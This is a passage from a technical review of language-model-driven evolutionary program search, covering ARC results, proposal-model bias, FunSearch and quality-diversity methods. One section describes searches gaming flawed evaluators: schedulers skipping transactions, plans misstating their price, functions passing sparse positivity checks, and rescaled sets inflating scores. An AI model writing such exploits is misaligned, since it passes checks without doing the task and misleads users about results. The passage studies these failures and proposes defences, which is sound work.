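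An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), language models wrote programs to carry out these rules. Each program's score was the share of example pairs it got right, so a puzzle with three pairs had only four possible scores.

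The experiment compared 6,000 independent samples per puzzle with 3,000 samples followed by 3,000 refinements. For each refinement, the system chose an earlier program, favoring high scorers, and showed the model which of that program's outputs were wrong. The table gives the percentage of the 400 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | One attempt | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples, 3,000 refinements | The same search after training |
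|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

Refinement roughly doubled the success rates of the two Qwen models in the table and helped Mistral less. Part of this gain may come from showing the model its errors, which would help even if the system chose programs at random. For the smallest model, the untrained search stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts.

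The last column shows results from a method that learns from failed programs without partial credit. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose answers are the program's own outputs. Pourcel and colleagues relabelled failed programs as solutions to these new puzzles and trained the models on them. In a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter model, training only on correct programs raised the success rate on the training puzzles from 29.3% to 34.7%. Relabelling a mixture of the best and worst programs brought it to 36.5%, so the correct programs accounted for most of the gain.

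Nobody appears to have published a test of evolutionary program search that changes only how finely the score is graded. *EvoLM* (2026) makes a similar comparison in reinforcement learning. It trains a model to write criteria for judging answers, and compares a reward of 0 or 1 with one that depends on the size of the judge's margin. Switching to the margin alone lowered results on two benchmarks, which the paper attributes to noise from badly formatted criteria. Adding a reward for correct formatting reversed the loss. Finer grading can therefore lower results if the extra detail is mostly noise.

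### When a strong model needs less feedback

Classical optimizers also depend on partial credit. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens at only one of about a million settings. If the score records only whether the lock is open, any search that never repeats a setting needs about 524,000 tries on average. If the score is the number of correct switches, a hill climber needs at most 21 tries, one for the starting position and one for each switch. A failure on a pass-or-fail target therefore does not show that program search is harder to retarget than a hill climber.

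Some classical methods avoid the problem by using more information than the score. A SAT solver reads the clauses and works out which settings they rule out. A language model can also use a description of the target in its prompt. If the model makes each of ten necessary improvements with probability 1/2 instead of 1/100, all ten appear together once in 1,024 draws on average. That is about as many draws as the weaker model needed with a graded score. A model that can apply the idea behind the improvements may make several together, which raises the chance further.

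The ARC results fit this calculation. With one attempt and no search, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the untrained open models solved with 6,000 attempts. GPT-5-Thinking likewise found correct programs for most of the tasks that Singhal and colleagues set, with at most five submissions per task.

But the advantage shrinks quickly as solutions get longer. If a solution needs 20 improvements, each with probability 1/2, making them all in a single jump takes about a million draws. In 16 independent attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of the problems on two of the three proof benchmarks, but with ProofEvolve it solved more than half of them.

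When a strong model succeeds without partial credit, it has learned the goal from the prompt. If a user replaces only the pass-or-fail evaluator, the model therefore keeps writing programs for the old goal. Changing the goal through the score alone requires partial credit for the new goal, unless the model already writes programs that meet it fairly often.

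## Preferences the model brings to the search

Partial credit lets a search follow a new score, but the programs it finds may also reflect the proposal model's preferences. The proposal model writes some kinds of program far more often than others, and selection has to overcome this bias wherever it conflicts with the goal. An idealised model of the search shows how the bias and selection combine.

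### How a habit adds to a score

Suppose the search holds one program at a time. The language model edits it again and again, and for now the search accepts every edit, good or bad. In the long run it visits each program x with a steady frequency π(x), which depends only on the model and its prompt. Suppose also that the edits are reversible with respect to π. This means that for any two programs x and y,

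π(x) · P(x → y) = π(y) · P(y → x)

where P(x → y) is the probability that one edit turns x into y. The search then moves from x to y as often as from y to x.

Now add an evaluator that gives x the score f(x), and let the search accept each edit with probability

min(1, exp(β · change in score))

It accepts every edit that doesn't lower the score, and it accepts small losses more often than large ones. The positive number β sets how strict it is. With this rule, the search settles into frequencies proportional to

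π(x) · exp(β · f(x))

To check this, take a program y that scores higher than x. The search accepts every edit from x to y, so it makes this move at the rate π(x) · exp(βf(x)) · P(x → y). It accepts the reverse edit only with probability exp(β(f(x) − f(y))), so the return rate is π(y) · exp(βf(x)) · P(y → x). The two rates are equal by reversibility, so the frequencies do not change.

Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that the search favours programs with a high value of

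f(x) + (1/β) · ln π(x)

The evaluator supplies f(x), and the other term is the implicit objective.

For example, let β = 2, and suppose design A scores 10 and design B scores 12. On score alone, B would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as A. But if unselected edits produce A 1,000 times as often as B, A is about 18 times as likely as B overall. The habit of producing A has the same effect as adding (ln 1,000)/2, or about 3.5, points to A's score, which is more than B's lead of 2. A higher β makes the search stricter and reduces this effect. At β = 10, the habit is equivalent to only 0.7 points, and B is about 485,000 times as likely as A.

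If the user changes just the sign of the score, only the first term changes. With β = 2, the search would then favour A by about 55,000 to 1, so it would look easy to direct towards low scores and hard to direct towards high ones.

Real systems keep many programs, show the model several at once and change the prompt as they go, so π shifts during a run. The formula is a guide to what to look for, but its numbers are not predictions.

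### What greedy selection removes and what it leaves

A greedy search never accepts a lower score, which corresponds to an unlimited β. The model's habits then cannot move the search from a better program back to a worse one, so they don't influence which edits it accepts.

The model's habits still determine what the search can reach, because a greedy search advances only when the model writes an improvement and can't accept a lower score as a step towards a higher one. Training a model to refuse certain requests can have an even stronger effect, because if π, the model's probability of writing a program, is zero, the search can't find that program, however high it would score.

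When programs have equal scores, greedy selection also lets the language model's preferences determine which one the search returns. A search that accepts ties moves among these programs and, in the idealised model, visits each in proportion to π as long as edits connect them. Repeated sampling also preserves the language model's odds between tied programs.

A user can take over this choice by adding a tie-breaker to the score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this after FunSearch had found a complete I(12, 7) admissible set, because they wanted a `priority` function that was easier to understand. They scored each function by the size of its set, minus a millionth of a point for every vector that the greedy procedure had to leave out even though it ranked above some member. There are only 3¹² = 531,441 vectors, so the deductions total less than one point and cannot outweigh a member of the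 set. Starting from its earlier function, FunSearch produced a longer one whose regularities were easier for the researchers to see.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* compared greedy selection with simulated annealing, which uses the rule above and gradually raises β. On XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, both searches, and a third that ran in parallel with different instructions, ended in the same conventional region, with trees five to seven levels deep and moderate values for the other settings. The paper attributes this to the language model's prior. But a model from another family could not get past the same test score either, and the paper also calls that ceiling a property of the search space. If the conventional settings are also the best ones, the model's prior and the scores would both favor them, and the experiment can't show which led the search there.

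### Are a language model's edits reversible?

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested the assumption that edits are reversible. They recorded 50,228 edits by a system that uses several language models to propose formulas for a dataset, and they picked the formulas to edit almost regardless of score. They fitted one number to each formula to represent how strongly the models favour it. If the edits are reversible, the difference between two formulas' numbers gives the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of editing one into the other and back.

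The correlation between the two was 0.92. The same procedure gave about 0 when the researchers redrew the target of each edit at random, and 0.97 on artificial data that were reversible by construction. In smaller tasks, such as turning one word into another whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, B = 2 and so on), the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, compared with about 0.4 in control tasks with meaningless strings. Reversibility is thus a good approximation for the formulas but a rougher one for the words.

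The fitted values also suggest that a model can strongly prefer one formula over another. If the edits were exactly reversible, a + b · (1 − e^(−x)) would be about 8,000 times as likely under π as a · tanh(bx + c) + d, a larger factor than in the example of designs A and B. Song and colleagues emphasise that the formulas the models favour do not necessarily fit the data better. Some of the preference may also come from the prompt's description of the data instead of from training.

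### Where edits lead without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) followed much longer sequences of edits, having Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite edit a program 300 times in a row and accepting every valid result. They ran 150 such chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. To compare structures, they reduced each program to an outline with placeholders for its actions, directions and tests, so that replacing "left" with "right" changes the program but not its outline.

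The median language-model chain visited only about 10 different outlines, while chains of classical random mutations from the same starting programs visited about 143. Some language-model chains ended up alternating between two programs, which is compatible with reversibility. A one-way loop through three would not be.

The number of outlines depended heavily on the instruction. The 30 chains asked for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 outlines, while the 30 asked for "a small mutation" averaged 1.7. The number also varied between models, from as few as one in 300 edits for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, though each model had only one chain per instruction. The distribution π therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and changing the prompt can make it much broader.

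Some of these chains may keep a structure more because the starting program had it than because the model favours it. A model asked for a small mutation can swap one direction for another, and a chain of such swaps never changes the program's outline.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) offers a way to tell the two apart. It studies chains in which language models repeatedly rewrite a text, and relates a measurable property of the final text to the same property of the first one:

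final value = I + s · initial value

If the slope s is near 1, the starting text still determines the result. If s is near 0, all chains end near the same value wherever they start. When s is below 1, the chains approach I/(1 − s) as they continue. The paper estimated this value from the first 10 rewrites and compared it with the texts after 50 rewrites. The method would also work for properties of programs, such as length.

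Gurkan and colleagues acknowledge that their small language is less common in training data than ordinary programming languages, and that they measured what programs look like rather than what they do. They also leave open whether selection would push the chains out of the regions where they settle.

### FunSearch's symmetric sets

A preference that the score doesn't explain also appeared in a search with selection. FunSearch found three complete I(12, 7) sets, and all three had the symmetry that Ellenberg noticed, though fewer than 1% of such sets have it. Their 12 digit positions fall into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within a group leaves the set unchanged. The symmetry is rare because swapping certain 1s and 2s in any complete set gives another complete set, usually a less regular one. If FunSearch had drawn complete sets at random, the chance of getting three symmetric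 ones would have been below one in a million.

Every complete I(12, 7) set has 792 members, so all complete sets get the same score. The score could have favoured symmetry only before the search found a complete set, if symmetric programs tended to build larger incomplete sets.

In the first function that FunSearch found for a complete set, the position i matters only through its remainder after division by 4, so the function treats positions 0, 4 and 8 alike. This regularity may well come from the proposal model, Codey, which learned from code in which people often use one rule for many positions.

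The archive may have contributed too. Among programs with identical results, it samples shorter ones more often, and a rule for four groups is shorter than twelve separate rules. On the most natural reading of the formula, the shortest program in a cluster is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be drawn as the longest. This bias could add up over many generations, but it seems too weak to explain the pattern on its own.

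People had also decided to search for short functions instead of lists of vectors. A function of a few lines can hardly treat each of the 12 positions differently, whoever writes it, and an irregular set might need a long list of exceptions. Much of the symmetry could therefore come from that decision.

The control with random mutations replaced only the language model, so it could have helped distinguish these explanations. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran it only on I(15, 10), where they had already imposed symmetry. The three sets are good evidence of a preference that was not part of the final score, but they don't show that the model was its main source.

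### Common edits and useful edits

The EvoTrace dataset shows which edits language models make most often in searches with selection. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the roughly 10,500 edits in its 121 runs into nine overlapping types. Adjusting numerical constants was the most common. Three less frequent types were the most likely to raise the score:

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Odds of raising the score, compared with other edits |
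|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a software library | 104 | 3.58 times |
| Doing the same computation faster | 464 | 1.61 times |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 times |

This suggests that the models' habits direct much of the search away from the most useful edits. However, the odds don't show how much an edit raises the score, or whether more edits of the same type would have worked. For example, a program that already uses the right library gains nothing from adding it again. Adjusting constants was also about 1.3 times as common among the edits that set a new best score as among all edits, so it was often worthwhile. The figure for libraries is the least certain, because the language model and a human reviewer did not agree well on that type alone.

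The models also often restored code that the search had discarded. In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored code that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations before. In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 within a few iterations, and later deleted and restored the same line again. This pattern is consistent with drift around a few programs that the models favour.

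*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* describes the restored lines as exact copies in its main text, but according to its appendix, the overall rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact copies is therefore probably below 30%. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is expected because new lines have more and more deleted lines to match as a run continues.

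The form of the model's reply also affects this behaviour. On one programming-contest task, when DeepSeek's reasoning model returned a list of edits, 20% of the changed code consisted of deleted lines brought back with different numbers. When the same model rewrote the whole program each time, the share was 2%. As in the chains without selection, part of what looks like a fixed habit of the model depends on how the system asks for changes.

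### Attempts to widen the search

These habits matter most when the best solution lies far from what the model usually proposes. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared three language models with CMA-ES, a classical optimizer, and with Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. The language models did well on mathematical functions with many good regions, where it was enough to move greedily into any plausible one. On physical tasks with an isolated optimum, all three did worse than both CMA-ES and Centaur. They also covered less of the search space than any other method. When a tree search directed the language models' proposals, they covered more than every other method, so changing the search around a model can make up for its narrow coverage.

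*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) finds that searches for molecules, for nodes to monitor in a network and for faster GPU routines tend to stay with the principles behind their early gains. Sampling more randomly, using several language models or adding material from outside the search can make the candidates more diverse, but the same principle continues to dominate the solutions that the search keeps. The model may not be solely responsible, because an archive that rewards early success fills up with programs built on one principle, and those programs then appear in the prompts.

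Asking for several alternatives at once is a cheaper remedy. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that separate calls with similar parent programs can return near-duplicates, because no call includes information about the others. Their system, which builds on OpenEvolve, therefore requests up to seven distinct programs in a single reply. It requests more when an island has stopped improving and fewer when every recent reply has improved the archive. Yang and colleagues report better results for the same spending on mathematical and GPU tasks. Seven distinct programs may still share one principle, so the method doesn't necessarily solve the problem that *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* describes.

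### Changing only the score

These experiments are indirect evidence about retargeting, because none of them gives the same search an opposite goal. Nobody appears to have published a run of evolutionary program search that keeps the model, prompt and seed program the same and changes only the score, either to measure a different goal or to the negative of the original score.

Some studies come close by changing what the model learns about a goal while keeping the goal itself the same. *RoboMorph* (2024), which uses language models to evolve robot designs, hid the scores from the model, and the designs still improved. Showing the scores helped only slightly and could reduce diversity. *Lineage Is Memory* varies both whether new programs inherit from a parent and how much feedback the model receives, with ten runs per combination. The tie-breaker for I(12, 7) did change the score, but only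 slightly, and the search began from a finished solution.

The missing experiment would run three versions of one search, all with a neutral prompt that leaves out the scores. One would maximise a score f, one would maximise −f, and one would give every valid program the same score. The constant-score version would show what the model tends to write within this loop. That version would have to run without any preference for short programs, which FunSearch's archive would otherwise apply to the whole population at once.

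In the idealised model, multiplying a program's frequency under f by its frequency under −f cancels the two scores and leaves a number proportional to π(x)². For designs A and B, the odds in favour of A were about 18 under one score and 55,000 under the other. The square root of their product is about 1,000, which matches the model's own odds in favour of A. Real searches seldom produce the same program twice, so an experimenter would count traits instead, such as symmetry or the use of a particular library. A trait that is equally common under all three scores reflects the model or the setup, not the evaluator.

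The experiment would still need a control for difficulty, since low values of f may be harder to reach than high ones. One control is to run the same loop on the same targets with random mutations, which don't reflect habits learned from people's code. The most demanding version of the experiment would reward solutions that few programmers would write, such as admissible sets with as little symmetry as possible.

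## Searches that satisfy the score but not its purpose

A faulty evaluator can accidentally reward something other than the intended task described in the prompt. Oved and colleagues found such a case when they checked the winning programs in their comparison by tokens. On a task to schedule 300 transactions for high throughput, the winning program scheduled only three. The evaluator did not check for missing transactions, so this program scored about five times as high as the best independent sample.

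Only 3 of 120 runs ended with a program that left out transactions. In the worst of these runs, the 69 best programs all used this exploit. Selection had spread it even though the prompt still described the full task, which is what we would expect if the evaluator sets the goal.

The other 117 runs are harder to explain on that view. They used the same evaluator and model, and the exploit scored about 21,000 points, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. A search that depended only on the score should have found the exploit more often. The model probably seldom writes a scheduler that drops nearly everything, so there was rarely one to select.

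If each run has a 3 in 120 chance of ending in an exploit, someone who makes 40 runs and keeps the best will end up with an exploit about 64% of the time.

The evaluator has to test even requirements that seem too obvious to mention. It can fail because it has a flaw that programs can exploit, it tests too few inputs, or its scores are noisy, so some programs score well by luck.

### Flaws that programs exploit

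Oved and colleagues checked the best program from nearly every run on five tasks.

| Task | Invalid programs that the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules that leave out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that send no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
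| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | None found | 0 of 120 |

On Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated a plan's price from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could lower the price by changing the data. Running the program again gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the original network exposed the error. The two mathematical evaluators validate the output themselves, which may be why the audit found nothing there.

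Some of the loopholes that AlphaEvolve used in the study by Georgiev and colleagues came from checking a condition such as positivity at only a limited number of points. For example, suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(100πx)

equals 0.01 at every tested point but falls to −0.99 halfway between them. A grid ten times finer rejects this function but accepts the same one with 1,000 in place of 100. A reliable test also needs a limit on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds L and the points are h apart, its value anywhere is at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest tested point. The evaluator can then require every tested value to be greater than Lh/2, although this also rejects some valid functions.

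Missing type checks can be just as harmful. In the problem about sums and differences of sets, a program returns a set U of non-negative whole numbers that includes 0. Its score is

1 + ln(|U − U| / |U + U|) / ln(2 · max(U) + 1)

where |U − U| and |U + U| count the different differences and sums. The set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences and six sums, so it scores about 1.08. If the evaluator forgets to require whole numbers, a program can divide everything by 100 and return {0, 0.01, 0.03}. The counts stay the same, but the denominator shrinks from ln 7 to ln 1.06, and the score jumps to about 3.65. AlphaEvolve's result was 1.158.

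Beck and colleagues observed programs exploiting the evaluator on this problem, though they do not describe how. They responded by requiring whole numbers, rejecting duplicates and infinite values, and limiting the size of the numbers. Very large numbers can overflow the 64 bits the computer uses for each one and give wrong results. Their evaluator also recomputes the score and rejects any program that reports a different one.

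Numerical tolerance usually does less damage, but it matters for records. Computers round their calculations, so evaluators often allow circles to overlap very slightly. With 26 circles and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, this can add at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ to the sum of the radii, because shrinking every radius by 10⁻¹⁰ makes the packing valid again. That difference is too small to matter in practical use. But a rival result from the Evölther system failed the strict check that Beck and colleagues used for their record. After they shrank its circles enough to pass, it still beat their packing by about 10⁻¹⁵. They warn that at this precision, even the order of the calculations can determine whether a packing is valid.

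### Programs fitted to their test inputs

Even an evaluator without such flaws can reward programs that work only on the inputs it uses, a problem called overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues checked for it in their contest runs, where the search had access only to scores on public tests. They re-scored the programs on the private tests that the contest site AtCoder uses for final judging.

The study covers 30 framework-problem pairs. According to its appendix, the private result improved in 9, stayed the same in 12 and got worse in 9. According to the main text, two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but the appendix lists three: EvoX on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. GEPA overfit on 1 of 7.

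Six of the nine losses were small, at under 70 AtCoder rating points, and the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. With so few runs, this contrast may be due to chance rather than a difference between the frameworks.

These runs often adjusted numerical constants, which may explain some of the overfitting, since a constant that suits the public inputs may not suit others. Repeating the public test would not reveal the overfitting, because the program does perform better on those inputs.

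### Lucky scores

When the evaluator is noisy, by contrast, repeating the test reveals the problem. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment on scaffolds for competition mathematics, the noise came from GPT-4.1 nano, the small model that answered the questions, because its answers varied between attempts.

The highest of many noisy scores is, on average, higher than the 
true quality of the candidate that received it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If 50 scaffolds are equally good and each measured accuracy has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the highest of the 50 measurements is on average 2.25σ too high.

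The paper's own figures give an idea of σ. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points takes more than 60 evaluations per question. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with only three, as in these searches, it is about

0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points

The winner would then look about 5 points better than it is. With 1,000 scaffolds instead of 50, it would look about 7 points better, so a longer search makes the error larger.

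This roughly matches how much more accuracy the chosen scaffolds lost on new questions than a majority vote did. Nobody had picked the majority vote for its score, so selection had not inflated that score, and its smaller loss probably happened because the new questions were harder. Retesting the chosen scaffolds ten times also lowered their accuracy on the original questions, which suggests that luck, rather than overfitting, had raised their original scores. All of them did worse than the majority vote on the new questions.

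If the candidates really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies. With normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When τ equals σ, half of the lead is due to luck. The user still gets a better scaffold than by choosing at random, but its score overstates how good it is.

Noise can also stall an evolutionary search, because a program that scores too high by chance sets the score that later programs have to beat. Suppose a program's stored score is 5 points too high, and an edit improves the program by 3 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the improved program beats the stored score less than one time in five.

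Hill Sampling keeps its best score without retesting the program. This is harmless on circle packing, because if a randomized program finds a better packing, that packing is valid even if the program would rarely find it again. A lucky score is misleading only when the user cares about the program's typical performance.

Even a perfectly measured average can be the wrong goal. Gideoni and colleagues compare a scaffold that always scores 20% with one that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. They recommend choosing the scaffold that is most likely to beat all the others in a single run.

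### What more samples do when the evaluator makes mistakes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that extra samples cannot overcome an imperfect verifier, meaning an evaluator that accepts some wrong answers. Suppose a sample is correct with probability r, and the evaluator accepts a wrong sample with probability f. If the user keeps the first sample that passes, it is correct with probability

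r / (r + (1 − r) · f)

Suppose an evaluator passes every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If 20% of a model's programs are correct, about 96% of those that pass will be correct. That share falls to about 50% if 1% of the model's programs are correct, and to about 9% if 0.1% are. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that something passes but does not change these percentages. A weak model with a large sampling budget therefore cannot replace a strong one when the evaluator passes some incorrect programs, even if the weak model produces correct ones.

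When a search uses a graded score, drawing more samples can make an exploit more likely to win. If the model writes an exploit once in 10,000 draws on average, and the exploit outscores every legitimate program, it wins about 1% of searches with 100 draws and 63% of searches with 10,000. Oved and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for this danger of taking the maximum over many runs. They also mention a 2026 audit in which Shreshth Rajan measured how often evaluators used to train code models accept incorrect solutions. In their own audit, they add that selection can fill an archive with copies of the exploit.

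### Remedies and their costs

Stricter calculations often take little extra computing. A search can use a small tolerance while it runs and remove it at the end. Beck and colleagues did this in most of their circle-packing experiments by subtracting 10⁻¹² from each radius, which lowers the total by only 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Exact arithmetic takes more computing, but a user can reserve it for the few results that might be records.

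A search can check for skipped work without testing every program twice. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it scored higher than every program that had already passed their check. This took about six extra runs per search instead of 200. They point out that an evaluator could avoid these runs too by recording how much of the task each program completed.

People can guard against overfitting by withholding some test inputs from the search, as Google did with half of the matrix shapes in its kernel experiment. This leaves fewer inputs to guide the search. If people repeatedly use the withheld inputs to choose between programs, those inputs become part of the selection and lose their value as a check.

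Repeated evaluation is the most expensive remedy. Testing one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, and cutting the noise to 0.5 points would raise that cost more than twentyfold. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend a quick test for every candidate and a longer one for the best 20%. For 50 scaffolds, this takes 250 evaluations (three for each scaffold and ten more for each of the top ten), compared with 500 if every scaffold gets ten. This procedure found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, a method simple enough for anyone to write by hand.

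Human inspection can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it takes time from skilled people, especially when the program is long. In mathematics, people can inspect a program's output rather than its code. Georgiev and colleagues could often analyse a final construction even when the program that found it was hard to interpret.

### Language models and blind mutation

Evolutionary searches exploited flaws in their evaluators long before they used language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published by Joel Lehman and others in 2020, collects anecdotes about this. It is unclear whether searches that use a language model exploit such flaws more readily than those that use blind mutation, because nobody appears to have run both against the same flawed evaluator.

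A language model could find exploits more or less readily than random mutation does. If the prompt includes the evaluator's code, as it does in Hill Sampling, the model may detect a missing check. It can also write exploits with parts that have to fit together, such as a Cloudcast plan with altered network data, which random edits would rarely produce. But a language model's edits are usually aimed at the program the prompt describes, while random mutations are not. If deleting one line makes a scheduler skip most of its transactions, random mutation may find that exploit sooner.

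The choice of language model may also matter. Three of 120 transaction-scheduling runs with GPT-5 mini ended in an exploit, compared with none of 118 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if the two models were equally likely to produce exploits, all three would come from GPT-5 mini about 13% of the time. On Cloudcast, Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced three winning programs that misstated their price.

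Researchers could test how searches find flaws in an evaluator by planting several known ones, some that a program can exploit after a single deletion and others that require new code. One search would use random mutation, and two would use a language model, one with the evaluator's code in its prompt and one without it. Researchers would count how many valid programs each search produces before it finds each flaw. If the language model finds many more flaws when it can read the evaluator's code, hiding that code would be an easy safeguard, though it would also hide the exact definition of the goal from the model.

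## Novelty and interestingness as targets

Every evaluator described so far scores each program by itself, so apart from noise, the same program always gets the same score. Some goals can't be scored this way. If a designer wants game levels unlike any made so far, each level has to be compared with the earlier ones. Searches for such goals are older than language models and have their own way of specifying what to look for.

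### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how well it performs. The user supplies a function dist that measures how differently two candidates behave. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), with i running from 1 to k

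Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is closest to that of x. They come from the current population and from an archive, which permanently stores every candidate whose novelty exceeded a threshold when it first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to earlier behaviours.

In the main experiment, small neural networks steered a simulated robot through a maze. A network's behaviour was the point where its robot stopped, and dist was the squared distance between two such points. Suppose k = 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). A robot that stops at (1, 1) has a novelty of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, while one that stops at (6, 0) has (25 + 36)/2 = 30.5. A second robot that stops at (6, 0) scores only 12.5 and a third scores 0, whereas a fixed function f(x) would give the same behaviour the same score each time.

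Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for stopping close to the exit of a maze. They used two mazes with dead ends near the exit, and a robot in a dead end had to move away from the exit to make progress. On the easier maze, both searches succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and the other search needed 56,334. Choosing parents at random succeeded in only 21 runs. On the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and random choice in 4, so the closeness score gave no useful guidance there.

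People still influenced the direction of the search by choosing what counted as behaviour. The robot's stopping point suited this task because reaching the exit depends on where the robot stops. Lehman and Stanley stress that the measure has to fit the problem. A user would retarget novelty search by changing dist, since there is no score to change.

### Keeping the best program of each kind

Novelty search ignores quality, but many users want both variety and quality. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced MAP-Elites for this purpose in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. AlphaEvolve's archive is partly based on this algorithm. The user chooses a score and a few *behaviour descriptors*, which are measurable features such as a robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides each descriptor's range into intervals, which together form a grid. Each cell holds at most one candidate.

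At each step, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random, changes a copy of the candidate in it, and measures the score and descriptors of the result. The new candidate enters the cell that matches its descriptors if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a worse score.

For example, suppose a search evolves programs that pack 26 circles into a square. The score is the sum of the radii, and the two descriptors are the program's length and its running time. After a while, the grid might look like this:

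| | Under 1 second | 1 to 10 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | empty | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| 50 to 100 lines | 2.50 | 2.58 | empty |
| Over 100 lines | empty | 2.60 | 2.62 |

The search now produces a program of 30 lines that runs in half a second and scores 2.41. It scores lower than all six stored programs, but its cell is empty, so the algorithm keeps it. Another new program has 150 lines, runs for 20 seconds and scores 2.61. It beats five of the original six, but the sixth occupies its cell, so the algorithm discards it. An archive of the six highest scorers would discard the first program and keep the second.

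The weak program is now as likely as any other to become the next parent. If an edit adds a numerical optimizer to it, the result might have 80 lines, run for 15 seconds and score 2.63, which would fill another empty cell and set a new record. Mouret and Clune give this as one reason MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than a search that looks only for the best, though they describe their data as preliminary.

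*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) defines quality-diversity methods by their unusual objective function, which returns a descriptor as well as a score, so the goal input has two parts. If the user replaces running time with memory use as the descriptor, different programs survive even though every score stays the same. With blind mutation, this change affects the search only through selection. It is hard to tell whether an empty cell in the descriptor space means that the search failed to find a suitable program or that none exists.

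### From mutation to judgement

Language models were first used in these searches to generate changes. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman and colleagues used one in place of random mutation inside MAP-Elites, which sorted simulated robots into a grid by height, width and mass, with 12 intervals each, for a total of 1,728 cells. The search began with one hand-designed robot. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, the model had been trained on code changes paired with programmers' descriptions of them, and the system requested each change with a message drawn at random from a fixed, generic list. The messages specified no particular size or mass, so selection had to spread the robots over the grid. The same survey describes MarioGPT, which uses novelty search to collect varied Super Mario levels from a language model trained on existing ones.

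Unlike a robot's height, which software can measure, a story's genre can't be calculated with a simple formula. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), language models write the texts, rate them and sort them into the grid. To rate a text, the system prompts a model with the question of whether it is a good text on the topic and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It uses a similar method to place stories on a scale from romance to horror. The experiments covered opinions about plant-based food and stories about a spy and a politician. Each run had 2,000 iterations.

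The usual measure of success, the QD score, adds up the quality of the best text in each cell. The method clearly beat four simpler methods on this measure, but the quality ratings came from the same model that guided the search. People then rated a sample of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. On a QD score based on their ratings, the method got 0.772, almost the same as the 0.767 for the simplest baseline, plain sampling from a fixed prompt. They rated the texts from plain sampling slightly higher for quality, 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9. The method still beat the other three baselines by human ratings.

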